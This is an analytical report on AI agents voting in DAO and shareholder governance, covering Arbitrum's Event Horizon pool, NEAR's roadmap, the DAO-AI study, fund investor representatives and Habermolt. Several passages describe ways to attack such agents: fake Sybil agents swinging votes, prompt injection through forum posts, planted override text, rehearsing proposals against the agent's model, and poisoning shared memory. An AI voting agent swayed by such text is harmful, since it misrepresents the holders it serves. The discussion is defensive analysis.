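AI agents make Sybil attacks easier because the attacker no longer has to vote by hand. With 90 agents in favour and 60 against, 31 fake agents voting against would reverse the result. Setting them up would take about an hour at two minutes each, plus whatever it took to get past the identity checks. The fake agents would also vote on every later proposal. A language model could write different preferences for each one, which would make their conversations harder to match to one another.

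Attackers had a reason to target Event Horizon's agents, because Arbitrum votes can be bought. In April 2025 someone paid 5 ether, about $10,000, to control the votes of 19.3 million ARB tokens in an election, according to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*. The buyer used LobbyFi, a market where token holders rent out their votes. At that price, control of Event Horizon's seven million tokens was worth about $3,600 in each ballot.

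The number of fake agents an attacker needs to swing a vote depends more on the margin among the genuine agents than on the size of the pool. If 1,000 genuine agents split 510 to 490, 21 fakes voting with the minority are enough. Event Horizon had instead expected the pool to become safer as it grew, since an attacker would need more fakes to outvote the genuine agents.

### A promise to abstain

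Delegates also worried that the pool might decide important votes, so Event Horizon offered to abstain whenever a vote was contentious and the pool was likely to decide it. Event Horizon wrote that, with that promise and the custodians' veto, the pool posed "effectively zero risk to the DAO".

The promise defeated much of the pool's purpose. Event Horizon had created the pool because small holders had no reason to vote when they could not change the result. Under the promise, they again could not change the result of a close vote. They could still send other delegates a signal, learn how governance worked and test the agents, but those benefits do not require 7,000,000 tokens.

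The promise would also have been hard to keep, because Event Horizon had to judge whether a vote would be close before it ended, and many delegates vote late. Entropy's *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO Procedures to Become Living Documents* reports that about 42% of the voting power in public elections on Arbitrum was cast in the last 24 hours.

Abstaining could also help a proposal pass, because Arbitrum counts abstentions and votes in favour towards the quorum, but not votes against. In spring 2025 the quorum for ordinary proposals was 3% of about 4.3 billion votable tokens, or 129 million ARB.

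Suppose most of the agents oppose a proposal, and voters outside the pool cast 124 million ARB for it and 120 million against. If the pool doesn't vote, the proposal fails because it is 5 million short of the quorum. If the pool votes against, the proposal loses by 127 million to 124 million. But if Event Horizon keeps its promise and abstains, the quorum count rises to 131 million and the proposal passes by 124 million to 120 million, so the pool has helped to pass a proposal that most of its agents oppose.

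The custodians' veto had the same flaw, because it also turned the pool's vote into an abstention. The pool would have had to leave its tokens out of the vote entirely to have no effect on a contested decision.

### The proposal to cut the delegation

L2BEAT, a research organisation and large Arbitrum delegate, had voted for the original experiment, but in May 2025 it asked the DAO to reconsider. L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* argued that the pool had brought few community members into governance and that the DAO had never approved AI voting. By then the pool was the DAO's 19th largest delegate.

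L2BEAT thought agents were worth testing, but only with too few tokens to affect decisions. It offered the DAO three options: approve the switch and leave the delegation at 7,000,000 ARB (A), approve the switch and cut the delegation to 100,000 ARB (B), or end the experiment (C). Event Horizon supported holding the vote and left the size of the delegation to the delegates.

Many of those who backed B liked the experiment but objected that Event Horizon had changed it without asking. The governance committee of GMX, a trading platform, had tried the agents and found them very responsive. L2BEAT's governance team, krst, Sinkas and Manugotsuka, in *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, added that 100,000 ARB would not make the pool an attractive target for capture. That amount was also about as much as some other active delegates had.

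SEEDGov, another delegate organisation, noted that the pool now had 187 active agents, although only 18 people had voted in December, and asked who controlled them. The tenfold rise could have happened because Event Horizon had made voting much easier and more people had joined, or because a few people had each set up many agents. Event Horizon admitted that it could not be certain that every agent belonged to a different person. An independent check of users' identities could have settled the question, but it would have reduced their privacy.

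Supporters of C wanted Event Horizon to apply again. Curia, a delegate, argued that the programme no longer matched the purpose the DAO had approved. Another delegate warned that if a project with 7 million ARB could change its aim without a vote, others would do the same. A few objected to AI voting itself, arguing that DAOs should be more human than the institutions they aim to replace.

Some delegates thought B cut too much and would have preferred to leave the pool with 500,000 or 1,000,000 ARB. Neither amount was on the ballot, so at least one of these delegates chose A.

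The agents voted too, and 189 of 218 chose to cut their own voting power. Their votes are weak evidence that 189 people had thought about the question and wanted less influence. An agent loses nothing when its pool shrinks, and the agents read the forum before voting, where they would have found Event Horizon and many delegates supporting the proposal.

The DAO voted from 29 May to 5 June 2025. The token figures come from L2BEAT's results page, *Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*.

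| Option | Tokens in the DAO's vote | Agents in the pool's own vote |
|---|---|---|
| A: keep 7,000,000 ARB | 1.0 million (0.5%) | 25 |
| B: cut to 100,000 ARB | 139.1 million (69.8%) | 189 |
| C: end the delegation | 15.8 million (7.9%) | 3 |
| Abstain | 43.5 million (21.8%) | 1 |

Option B would have won easily without the pool's 7 million votes. The custodians then began returning 6,900,000 ARB to the treasury, according to an update in the forum thread *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*.

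The cut reduced each agent's average share from about 32,000 ARB to about 460. In its mid-term report, Event Horizon had described votes of more than 1,000 ARB as meaningful, so by its own standard the average agent no longer had a meaningful vote.

### Using the agents to reach a quorum

The strongest practical objection to the cut was mainly about reaching quorum, not about AI. Changes to the DAO's constitution then needed a quorum of 5% of all votable tokens, about 215 million ARB. Turnout was not keeping up with the growing number of tokens in circulation, and had fallen from 8% of votable tokens in early 2024 to between 4% and 5% a year later, according to Arbitrum DAO's *[Constitutional] AIP* (2025), the proposal to lower this quorum to 4.5%.

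That reduction would lower the number of votes required by about 25 million ARB. JoJo, a delegate who disliked the switch to agents, pointed out that withdrawing 7 million active votes would cancel more than a quarter of the gain. At that stage JoJo favoured option A, only to keep the tokens voting. Event Horizon replied that helping votes reach quorum was one of the pool's functions.

Entropy, a firm that works on Arbitrum's governance, supported the experiment with minimal voting power, but abstained because it wanted L2BEAT to wait a week so that the cut would not endanger the vote on the lower quorum. FranklinDAO suggested moving the tokens to human delegates who had voted at least 75% of the time over the previous six months, with a limit of 500,000 ARB each. This would have kept the tokens active without relying on agents.

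The vote on the lower quorum passed in July 2025 without the returned tokens. It drew 215.7 million ARB in favour and 19 million in abstentions, about 20 million more than the required 214.6 million. The votes in favour alone exceeded the quorum by only about 1 million. The DAO also had to extend the voting period, which its rules provide for when a proposal reaches its quorum in the last two days.

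The agents supported the change as well, by 199 to 20 in Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] [Constitutional] AIP* (2025). Event Horizon had earlier posted a feedback report on the forum, with an imagined debate between two agents. The report suggested that the lower quorum expire unless the DAO renewed it.

Relying on agents to reach a quorum weakens the protection the quorum provides. Agents that vote on everything can provide enough votes without members giving proposals any more attention than before. A DAO that depends on these agents may also hesitate to remove them, as some Arbitrum delegates did, even when it doubts their judgement.

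The tokens in the pool also belonged to the DAO. Delaware law does not let a company vote its own shares or count them towards a quorum, since management could use them to outvote the real shareholders. Arbitrum had handed control of its tokens to outsiders, which reduced that risk. But it was still using its own treasury to help meet a quorum meant to test its members' participation.

The lower threshold was only a stopgap. By July, newly released tokens would push even the 4.5% quorum up to about 210 million ARB, as a reply in the forum thread *[Constitutional] AIP* explained. In 2026 the DAO therefore adopted a formula based on delegated voting power (DVP), which Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] [Constitutional] DVP Quorum for ArbitrumDAO* reproduces:

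Quorum = min{maximum, max{α × DVP, baseline}}

For constitutional proposals, α is 0.5, the baseline is 150 million ARB and the maximum is 450 million. When the DAO considered the formula, holders had delegated 348.6 million ARB, which gives a quorum of about 174.3 million.

Under this formula, withdrawing 6.9 million ARB from a pool that always votes would also lower the quorum by 3.45 million, so other voters would have to replace only half of the lost votes. A delegate who never votes does more harm than before, because every two tokens they hold raise the quorum by one. Reliable voters are therefore still valuable, and agents can be very reliable as long as someone keeps them running.

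### What became of the pool and its successor

Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]* proposed a larger plan. The team would train models to imitate leading delegates, so that people writing proposals could test them on the models before a vote. Other agents would debate proposals, score grant applications and track how grant winners used the money. A working group held its first call on 5 June 2025, the day the vote on the delegation ended, according to Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI] Working Group*. Its members agreed that bots should not post freely on the forum, because they would disrupt discussion.

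Several delegates feared that one supplier would capture AI governance at Arbitrum. A representative of x23.ai, a rival firm, wanted the DAO to split its delegation among several suppliers and compare their performance. Others suggested an open competition. Event Horizon answered that a single product often leads its field and that nobody was stopping competitors from building their own. But a supplier with millions of delegated tokens would have an advantage that a competitor could not get by building better software.

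Participants later warned in *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]* of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. Agents that read a public forum before they vote are seriously vulnerable to this, since anyone who can post there can try to influence all of them at once. One participant asked how the plan fitted with the anti-AI rules of the programme that pays Arbitrum's human delegates.

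Event Horizon intended to put the initiative to a Snapshot vote, but another participant pointed out that the plan contained no funding request and nothing the DAO needed to approve. The discussion ended with a revised text and no recorded vote.

Voting in the smaller pool continued for some months, with 384 votes in October 2025 and 385 in the election poll that closed on 3 December. In February 2026, its poll on the new quorum formula received one vote, which was against it. Two voters took part in a poll ending on 1 April about the DAO's code of conduct.

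By the end of April the DAO was considering whether to release 30,765 ether that its security council had frozen after a theft. With about three hours left to vote, nobody in the pool had voted on Aave Labs' *[ARBITRUM] Approve Release of Frozen ETH* (2026).

Human voters usually stop voting gradually. Event Horizon's agents were supposed to keep voting until their users told them to stop, and the nearly identical totals in late 2025 suggest that they did. The service probably broke down or Event Horizon switched it off, since it is unlikely that more than 380 users all withdrew within about two months.

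Other AI governance services closed around the same time. Shreves reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* that x23.ai shut down in September 2025 and Tally, the platform that hosted Arbitrum's on-chain votes, in March 2026. A DAO that relies on agents to reach quorum therefore depends on the finances of the company that runs them.

The collapse also exposed a danger in implicit delegation. The rule gives the whole block of tokens to whoever votes, so the only voter left in February 2026 could have directed all the pool's remaining tokens. If the DAO had renewed the original delegation instead of cutting it, that voter would have controlled 7,000,000 ARB.

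## AI proxies for token holders and shareholders

Event Horizon's agents at Arbitrum voted with tokens that belonged to the DAO. A more ambitious proposal would give each token holder or shareholder a personal AI proxy to cast their own votes as they would have. They would keep the right to vote, and could correct the proxy or take over from it at any time.

### Low turnout and concentrated power

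Average turnout in most DAOs is below 10% to 20%, according to Shreves, and fewer than 1% of holders often control 90% of the voting power. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) counted the voters on more than 3,000 proposals in eight large DAOs. Half of the proposals drew 145 voters or fewer, and a quarter drew ten or fewer.

Low turnout makes a takeover easier. Shreves reports that if holders of only 15% of the tokens vote, an attacker needs about 7.65% of the supply to control the result, just over half of the votes cast. If AI proxies raised turnout to 60%, the attacker would need just over 30%.

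The usual remedy is to delegate votes to human representatives, but someone has to pay them to read the proposals. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) models delegates who care only about their pay and the effort they put in. When one answer looks more likely to be right from the start, no payment rule can make honest voting strictly the best choice at every level of effort. A fixed budget also limits how accurate a large committee can be. Paying only the members of a large winning majority gives better results in the model, but delegates may still end up voting against their own judgement.

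An AI proxy costs very little per proposal and can read it without a reward, but it would do less to counter concentrated power. Suppose 1% of holders own 90% of the tokens, and they cast 49% of all tokens for a proposal and 41% against. Even if every small holder had a proxy, they could reverse the result only if more than nine tenths of their tokens went against the proposal.

### NEAR's plan for AI delegates

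NEAR is a blockchain whose token holders lock up tokens to get voting power in a body called House of Stake. The NEAR Foundation's *[Draft] AI Governance Product Roadmap* describes three phases. In the "support" phase, AI assistants summarise proposals and check that they are complete. In the "represent" phase, AI proxies vote on people's behalf. In the "organise" phase, agents make their own decisions and coordinate people, for example by forming a new committee for each proposal from the people who know most about it. The Foundation planned to give agents more autonomy only as they got better at reflecting holders' preferences.

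Most holders would begin with an archetype, an agent that represents one of the main clusters of opinion in the community. An earlier plan for Arbitrum, *AI Delegation on Arbitrum DAO* (2024), was simpler. It proposed five AI delegates, each with a fixed "bias prompt". Token holders would choose three of the prompts in a contest, and the other two would favour public goods and the DAO's long-term survival.

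A NEAR holder could then turn an archetype into a "digital twin" by giving it a private memory and its own documents. The holder could let the twin vote on some issues and keep the vote on others. After every proposal, the holder would rate how well the twin had represented them, and developers would use the ratings to improve it.

Archetypes save people the work of explaining their views from scratch, but they give power to whoever defines the clusters. According to the draft, the archetypes would approximately match most holders' views. A holder with unusual views might have to start from an archetype that conflicts with those views and correct it themselves.

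Under the draft, agents would also discuss proposals with one another and call in people only when there is major dissent. Only humans would have a veto. To enforce this, NEAR would need a way to tell people from agents, which was also a problem for Event Horizon's voting pool. People would also have to notice a bad decision in time to veto it. If the agents agreed because they had all started from similar archetypes, they might not call anyone in.

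### Which products NEAR released

The final version of the NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* keeps only three products because readers complained that the draft's scope was too broad.

| Product | Purpose | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal Dashboard | Helps people write and assess proposals | End of 2025 | Released as an early test version |
| Delegate Agent | Votes for holders on the basis of the dashboard's assessments | Early 2026 | Release unconfirmed |
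| Manager Agent | Adds and removes members of committees and other groups | Mid-2026 | Prototype reported, release unconfirmed |

The NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Dashboard (Alpha)* describes a dashboard that summarises proposals and discussions, checks drafts against a list of criteria and answers questions. One tester found that a chatbot on the site answered a question about Ukrainian history but gave only generic advice on how to submit a proposal to House of Stake. The developers later connected the chatbot to House of Stake's documents.

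The developers had also planned to include a preview of the AI delegate by the end of 2025. After reviewing the feedback, they stopped adding features so they could improve the existing ones. Jack Laing, who wrote the roadmap, expected it to be years before AI delegates held most of the voting power at NEAR, "if ever".

House of Stake has since published its own plan for April to December 2026, which concentrates on economic policy and does not mention AI delegates. The Foundation may not have dropped them, though, because its product team works separately from House of Stake. House of Stake is also working with Stanford researchers to study and prototype AI governance, according to its *Stanford OpenLab Research Partnership*.

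The plan's figures suggest that many NEAR holders may not want a delegate at all. By 23 March 2026, 425 addresses had locked tokens, but only 139 of them had delegated their votes. The other two thirds kept their votes. These holders had taken the trouble to lock their tokens, so they were probably more interested in governance than most. But some human delegates hardly voted despite having accumulated a lot of voting power, a problem that a working AI delegate would at least avoid.

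The manager agent could be more powerful than the delegate. The NEAR Foundation presents it as choosing who makes decisions rather than making them itself. An agent that chose the members of a grants committee could shape every grant without voting, and anyone who controlled the agent's instructions could gain control of the committee.

NEAR's slow progress is typical. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated to September 2026, classified 855 projects that combine AI agents and blockchains. Only ten described agents that take part in governance. Many more mentioned voting, but this usually meant that people who bought the project's token could vote.

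### Buterin's personal AI voters

In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal AI agents that would learn from their users' past actions and vote for them in DAOs. He wanted to counter voter apathy and reduce dependence on large token holders without central control, according to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*. If an agent was unsure of its user's view on an important question, it would ask and supply the background needed to answer.

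Voting through a personal AI agent differs from ordinary delegation, in which a holder picks a delegate once and then has little influence over particular votes. It also differs from using NEAR's delegate agent, a single program that many people would share or copy. A personal agent could vote against the majority whenever its user would have.

BeTrueCore, which promotes its own voting system, agrees with Buterin about the problem but wants people to keep casting their own votes, using cryptography to make the votes secret. Secrecy protects voters from pressure and bribery but does not give them more time to read proposals.

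Buterin warned about AI governance in a September 2025 post on X. He wrote that if an AI allocated funding, people would put text meant to override its instructions, along with demands for money, in as many places as they could. He preferred an open market of competing models, with human juries checking samples of their work.

Personal agents partly avoid this danger because an attacker has to influence thousands of agents with different instructions instead of one that controls the treasury. But most users would probably choose one of a few popular models, so one misleading proposal could still sway many agents, as it could in Event Horizon's pool.

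### Manipulating AI voters

Someone writing a proposal could also manipulate an agent without hidden instructions, by learning which kinds of argument tend to win its vote and writing accordingly. Politicians tailor their speeches to voters too, but anyone with access to the same model the agent uses can test a proposal on it as often as they like, which a politician can't do with a voter.

NEAR's design would make such rehearsal particularly easy. Authors can check a draft on the dashboard before they publish it, and the planned delegate would vote based on the dashboard's assessments. The check could help an author fix a vague budget, but a dishonest author could also keep rewording a bad proposal until it passed, without changing what the DAO would pay for.

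The Foundation could keep the criteria secret, but holders would find it harder to judge whether the delegate represented them. As a compromise, it could publish the agent's reasons only after the vote, although someone writing a proposal could still learn from earlier votes.

An attacker could also gradually corrupt the information an agent relies on. The NEAR Foundation draft notes this risk for agents with a shared memory, and suggests letting the people they represent veto additions to it. The veto helps only if someone reads the additions.

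Xia and colleagues found no unified account of the security risks that arise when AI agents take part in governance rather than only assist people. Until there is one, it is sensible to limit the damage a successful attack could do. One participant in NEAR's forum suggested capping the voting power that holders can delegate to the agent. A DAO could also require human approval for large payments, regardless of how the agents voted.

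### The DAO-AI study

Capponi and colleagues tested how often an AI agent would have voted with the winning side in real DAO votes. They collected 3,383 proposals from Aave, Uniswap, Lido, Balancer, Arbitrum, 1inch, Metis and Aura. Just over half came from Balancer and Aura.

The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Software tools gathered the text of each proposal, the forum discussion, the results of similar proposals, the progress of the vote and token prices. The model was instructed to maximise the organisation's long-term growth, and it chose one option and explained its choice. All its votes were simulated.

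The researchers measured agreement in two ways. The agent's score by tokens on a proposal is the share of voting power that went to the option it chose, and its score by heads is the share of voters who chose that option. If one holder votes yes with 900 tokens and nine holders vote no with 100 tokens between them, an agent that votes yes scores 90% by tokens and 10% by heads.

The researchers calculated how often each human voter had backed the winning option. They planned to compare the agent's average score with the median human voter's score.

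The agent chose the winning option in 92.5% of cases, compared with an average of 76.6% for human voters who had voted at least five times. Its average agreement was about 91%, whether votes were weighted by tokens or counted equally per voter.

The comparison with the median human is less clear. The study reports a median of 0.99 and a mean of 0.912 for the agent, and 0.96 and 0.908 for human voters. But 0.96 and 0.908 are also the agent's own median and mean when votes are counted by head rather than by token. This may be a coincidence, or the researchers may have compared the agent's scores by token with its scores by head and labelled the scores by head as human.

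They also broke the results down by type of proposal:

| Type of proposal | Number | Human agreement with the result | AI agreement with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, calls for a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Two options, no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| Several options, calls for a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Several options, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

Weighting these groups by size gives an average of about 88% for humans, well above the headline figure of 76.6%. The headline figure averages over voters, while the 88% presumably averages over proposals. Using the weighted average shrinks the agent's lead from 16 percentage points to about four.

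### What agreement with the result proves

Most of these votes were nearly unanimous, with the winning option receiving at least 98% of the voting power in three quarters of the proposals. Messias also found that most proposals in blockchain governance receive significant support. In November 2026, a NEAR proposal to issue fewer new tokens passed with 99.96% in favour, as EconoTimes' *NEAR House of Stake Voters Back Proposed Issuance Cut to 1.6%* (2026) reports.

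When a DAO passes nearly every proposal, an agent can match most results without reading anything. Suppose a DAO passes 950 of 1,000 proposals. An agent that always votes yes agrees with the result 95% of the time but never opposes a bad proposal. An agent that opposes all 50 of the proposals that failed, and also 80 of those that passed, agrees only 92% of the time but would be far more useful as a safeguard.

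Capponi and colleagues do not report how an agent that always voted yes would have scored on their data. A fairer test would score each agent separately on the proposals that passed and those that failed, and average the two scores. The agent that always votes yes would get 50%, and the more critical agent about 96%.

The agent picked the winning option in only 54.2% of the 156 contested proposals, those in which the winner had at most 60% of the voting power. It picked the winner in 58.1% of the 118 contested proposals with two options, and coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in 20.

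On these contested proposals, the agent agreed with 66.8% of voters when each voter counted equally, but with only 45.3% of the voting power. The agent may have been closer to ordinary members than to large holders, which would encourage anyone who wants AI to strengthen small voters, but an agent that always voted yes would produce the same pattern if small holders tended to support proposals and large holders voted against them.

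To test whether the agent was simply following the running tally, the researchers ran it again with only the information available when each proposal was published. It changed its vote on 134 proposals, but its agreement with the results fell only from 92.5% to 91.7%. So it was not mainly copying other voters, though it may have learned that most proposals pass.

The study also examined how the market reacted to the agent's choices. Depending on the type of proposal, the token's price rose after 32% to 52% of the decisions the agent supported, and after 46% to 48% of those the DAOs made. The 32% comes from the smallest group and is left out of the range given in the study's text. Neither the agent nor the humans did noticeably better than chance at choosing options that were followed by a price rise.

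Even a perfect score would not show that an AI can represent a particular person. An agent that always matched the majority would misrepresent everyone in the minority. The DAO-AI agent also had no information about any individual's preferences, since its job was to promote growth. To test a personal proxy, researchers would need to ask people how they would vote and compare their answers with the proxy's votes, especially on questions on which they disagree.

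### Who votes for fund investors now

Companies have a similar problem with absent voters. Many people own shares through a mutual fund, which pools investors' money. The fund is the shareholder, so its manager votes the shares. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir et al., 2025) argues that this gives great power to a few managers who know little about what their investors want.

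Since 2021, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have introduced programmes that let some investors influence shareholder votes. Investors choose from a list of voting policies, such as one that stresses environmental and social goals or one based on religious values, rather than voting on each proposal. Only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot.

The economist Luigi Zingales and colleagues have suggested a different remedy, an assembly of about 150 randomly chosen investors who would debate the ethical questions and write guidelines for the manager. The members would have time to hear from experts and one another. But millions of other investors would not take part directly, and companies might try to capture such a small group.

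### An AI representative for each investor

Fulay and colleagues propose an AI representative that learns each investor's preferences and estimates how they would vote. An investor might support climate proposals but make an exception for the industry they work in. A representative that has talked to the investor could capture that exception, which is hard to do with a menu of ready-made voting policies.

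Each investor's weight is the amount they have invested divided by the total in the fund. For each proposal, the AI estimates the probability that the investor would support it. The fund multiplies each probability by the investor's weight and adds up the results:

Support = sum over all investors of (share of the fund × probability of support)

The fund could then split its votes in that proportion or cast them all for the majority's choice. It could also round each probability to a yes or a no before adding them up, which can change the result. Suppose three investors own 60%, 30% and 10% of a fund, and the AI puts their chances of supporting a proposal at 55%, 20% and 90%. Weighted by holdings, these add up to 48% support, so the majority is against. With rounding, the first and third investors count as yes, and support rises to 70%. If the fund votes as one block, whoever chooses whether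 to round therefore determines which way it votes.

To build the representative, the fund could give a general language model a description of each investor and ask how that person would vote, or it could train a model further on each investor's past choices. Further training might make the predictions more accurate, but a model trained only on environmental votes might predict votes on executive pay poorly.

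Earlier research offers some hope that AI could predict how investors would vote. Fulay and colleagues cite work in which language models that had seen people's votes on policy statements accurately predicted their votes on new ones. In another study, long interviews made the predictions more accurate and less biased. These experiments did not involve shareholder votes, and Fulay and colleagues report no results of their own. They suggest collecting investors' real views on past proposals and checking whether the AI can predict them.

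They also hope that a representative could eventually vote as the investor would after studying the question. This would help people who have sensible values but no time. However, it would also make mistakes harder to detect. If the representative supported a limit on executive pay when the investor had always opposed such limits, it could claim to have voted as a better-informed version of the investor would, and the investor could not easily tell whether that was true.

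### Legal and practical obstacles

Fund managers have a legal duty to act in their investors' interests, but Fulay and colleagues consider it unsettled who would be responsible if an AI misrepresented an investor. Financial regulation is generally written for human decision-makers. Investors must also be able to challenge a vote, which is difficult if nobody can explain how the model reached it. Fulay and colleagues favour systems that disclose their criteria and let people correct errors.

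AI models may also represent some people less accurately than others. Research has found that models can predict the views of majority groups better than those of minorities, and can caricature minorities. A fund might then report good average accuracy while consistently mispredicting the views of some of its investors.

Representatives that share a model could make the same mistake at the same time. The paper compares this to the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading worsened a sudden fall in share prices. A vote usually takes weeks, so people have more time to step in, but a mistaken merger is harder to reverse than a bad trade.

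A representative needs information about an investor's preferences, but the investors who most need a representative are the least willing to provide it. An investor who will not pick from a short menu of policies may not sit through a long interview. The fund could infer preferences from age, income or other investments, but it would be guessing from the group a person belongs to. Fulay and colleagues expect that funds will have to balance accuracy against the time they ask of investors, and they want managers to run pilots to find out how much investors are willing to do.

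### Why a proxy's shares count towards a quorum

Unlike a board's quorum, which is based on the number of directors, the quorum at a shareholders' meeting of a Delaware company is based on the number of shares present or represented by proxy. A majority of the shares entitled to vote is enough unless the company's rules set a different quorum.

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 voting shares, and shareholders with 400,000 of them attend a meeting, which is too few for a quorum. If a proxy holder arrives with valid proxies for another 150,000, the meeting has 550,000 shares and can proceed. The extra shares count because their owners, who remain the shareholders, have authorised the proxy holder to represent them. The owners can normally withdraw that authority.

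An AI could help a meeting reach its quorum without being a member itself. Delaware's statute lets shareholders authorise another "person" to act for them, so naming a program as the proxy holder would be open to legal challenge. But a shareholder could appoint a human or company with instructions to follow the AI's choices, or have the AI fill in a voting form in the shareholder's own name.

By default, most British companies need two qualifying persons for a quorum at a general meeting, and someone holding a member's proxy can be one of them. A program could hardly be a qualifying person, so a very small meeting might lack a quorum if a program held the proxy instead of a human.

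AI representatives for fund investors would usually make no difference to the quorum. The fund owns the shares, and they already count if its manager votes all of them. The representatives would change only how the fund votes. AI proxies could raise attendance by representing people who own shares directly and ignore the voting forms.

### What asset managers already do with AI

Large asset managers have begun to use AI to help make their own proxy voting decisions. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan's asset management business was ending its use of proxy advisers, the outside firms that recommend how to vote. For votes at American companies, it would rely on an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ, which analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers.

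Two advisory firms had long influenced how many of the largest investors voted, which was a real concern. Managers who develop their own AI systems may disagree with one another more often. However, if a manager's system misreads an executive pay plan, for example, it could repeat the error at every company with a similar plan.

It also does little for the investors whose money is at stake. A platform of this kind helps managers apply their own policies more efficiently, whereas Fulay and colleagues want to use AI to find out what the investors think. The same software could in principle do both, but managers have less reason to pay for a system that might produce voting recommendations they disagree with.

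### The principal who never looks

Many people who set up an AI proxy will stop checking it, as some of Event Horizon's users probably did. A proxy can remain legally valid even if the person who gave it never checks it again, but it is harder to say whether that person is still meaningfully represented.

The case for allowing AI proxies is strongest when people would otherwise have no say, either because they do not vote or because a fund manager votes their shares without asking for their views. A proxy that voted as they wanted four times in five would be an improvement in both cases. People also leave standing instructions in other areas of life and do not expect to confirm them every month.

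In 2025 ExxonMobil began letting small shareholders give a standing instruction, which they can cancel at any time, to vote their shares as its board recommends. This raises turnout, but it gives the board a reliable block of votes from shareholders who have not considered the proposals. A personal AI proxy could at least vote against the board when the shareholder's views conflicted with its recommendation.

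The case against AI proxies is that representation requires more than a good initial match between proxy and principal. Fulay and colleagues emphasise that people must be able to authorise a representative and hold it to account. A principal who never checks how their proxy votes has authorised it but is not holding it to account. Their views may change after they lose a job or have a child, and the company behind the proxy may replace its model, but the proxy will keep voting based on old information about them.

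NEAR planned for users to rate their agents after each vote, but this does not solve the problem, because rating requires the attention that the proxy was meant to save. The few who do rate their agents will probably be the most engaged users. If developers use those ratings to improve a shared model, everyone else's agents may drift towards those users' opinions.

Occasional checks would take much less effort. Suppose a proxy casts 200 votes a year and gets 10% of them wrong. A user who checks ten random votes has a 65% chance of finding at least one mistake, and one who checks 20 has an 88% chance. The proxy could also ask the user about the few decisions where it was least certain, as Buterin suggested, although this would miss mistakes it was confident about. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes agents that would argue on a person's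 behalf as well as vote, and then return so that the person could revise their views.

A DAO or company could also let an AI proxy lapse unless the holder renewed it. Delaware law ends a shareholder's proxy after three years unless the proxy specifies a longer period. A one-year limit for AI proxies would end the proxies of people who had lost interest or died, but turnout would fall each time a batch of proxies expired.

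## Habermolt: AI representatives in public deliberation

Members of a deliberative assembly give reasons, listen to other people's, and may change their minds, whereas a proxy at a shareholders' meeting only needs to know how the principal wants to vote. An AI system that took a person's place in an assembly would have to argue for that person's views and give them up only for reasons the person would accept. In 2026 two research fellows, Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, opened Habermolt, a public website where AI agents try to represent people in this way.

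### From mediator to representative

Earlier projects mostly used AI as a mediator between people. The Habermas Machine, for example, reads a group's written opinions, drafts a statement the members might all accept and revises it after they criticise it. The members still do the reading and writing, so they can join only as many discussions as they have time for. An AI representative speaks in a participant's name while they are away. This saves them time, but the representative may say things they disagree with.

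*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar et al., 2025; first presented at a 2023 workshop) judges a representative by its effect on the group. A good one can replace the person without changing how well the outcome suits the participants, even if it uses different words. Jarrett and colleagues tested this on critiques that British volunteers had written of a mediator's draft statements on political questions. Models trained on such critiques could replace those of a whole group with little or no loss in agreement with the final statement. But another model estimated that agreement, and the mediator tended to disregard unusual critiques, so a representative could miss its person's main objection without affecting the score. In one example, a participant worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad, while the smaller trained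 model only praised the draft. Jarrett and colleagues wanted such models for simulations and did not advocate using them in place of accountable people.

### How a Habermolt agent takes part

A new user chats with an agent, which asks about their values and saves what seems important in a text file, its memory. Users can also connect an agent that they run themselves. In Low, Duys and colleagues' *HABERMOLT* (2026), the process continues as follows:

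1. The agent wakes on a schedule that the user sets, looks through the open discussions and joins those on which its memory seems to say enough about the user.
2. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences from that memory. The user may not even know that the discussion exists, but can also pick a topic and have the agent interview them about it first.
3. It reads the other agents' opinions and may propose a statement for the whole group.
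4. It ranks all the proposed statements by how well they fit its user's views, and the platform calculates a winner.

The agents never argue back and forth. They influence one another only through the opinions and statements they post.

Habermolt chooses the winner using the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one head to head wins. If none does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares the strength of these chains of victories.

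Discussions have no rounds, so a new statement can arrive after most agents have submitted their rankings. The platform then puts it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next run and reconsider. Low and colleagues call this an unbiased starting position, but the placement can decide the result. Suppose nine agents have ranked three statements, and each statement is the first choice of three agents. If a fourth statement enters in second place on every list, it beats each of the others six to three and becomes the group's position before any agent has assessed it.

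Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time, and the platform then recalculates the result. Every week it emails each user one recent action by their agent, picked by a language model as the most likely to misrepresent them. By late May 2026, Habermolt had hosted 140 discussions, in which 159 agents had posted 2,404 opinions.

### What went wrong

The agents' opinions were too similar. Low and colleagues measured this with a score that is close to 1 when two texts mean nearly the same thing. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745 within a discussion, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar.

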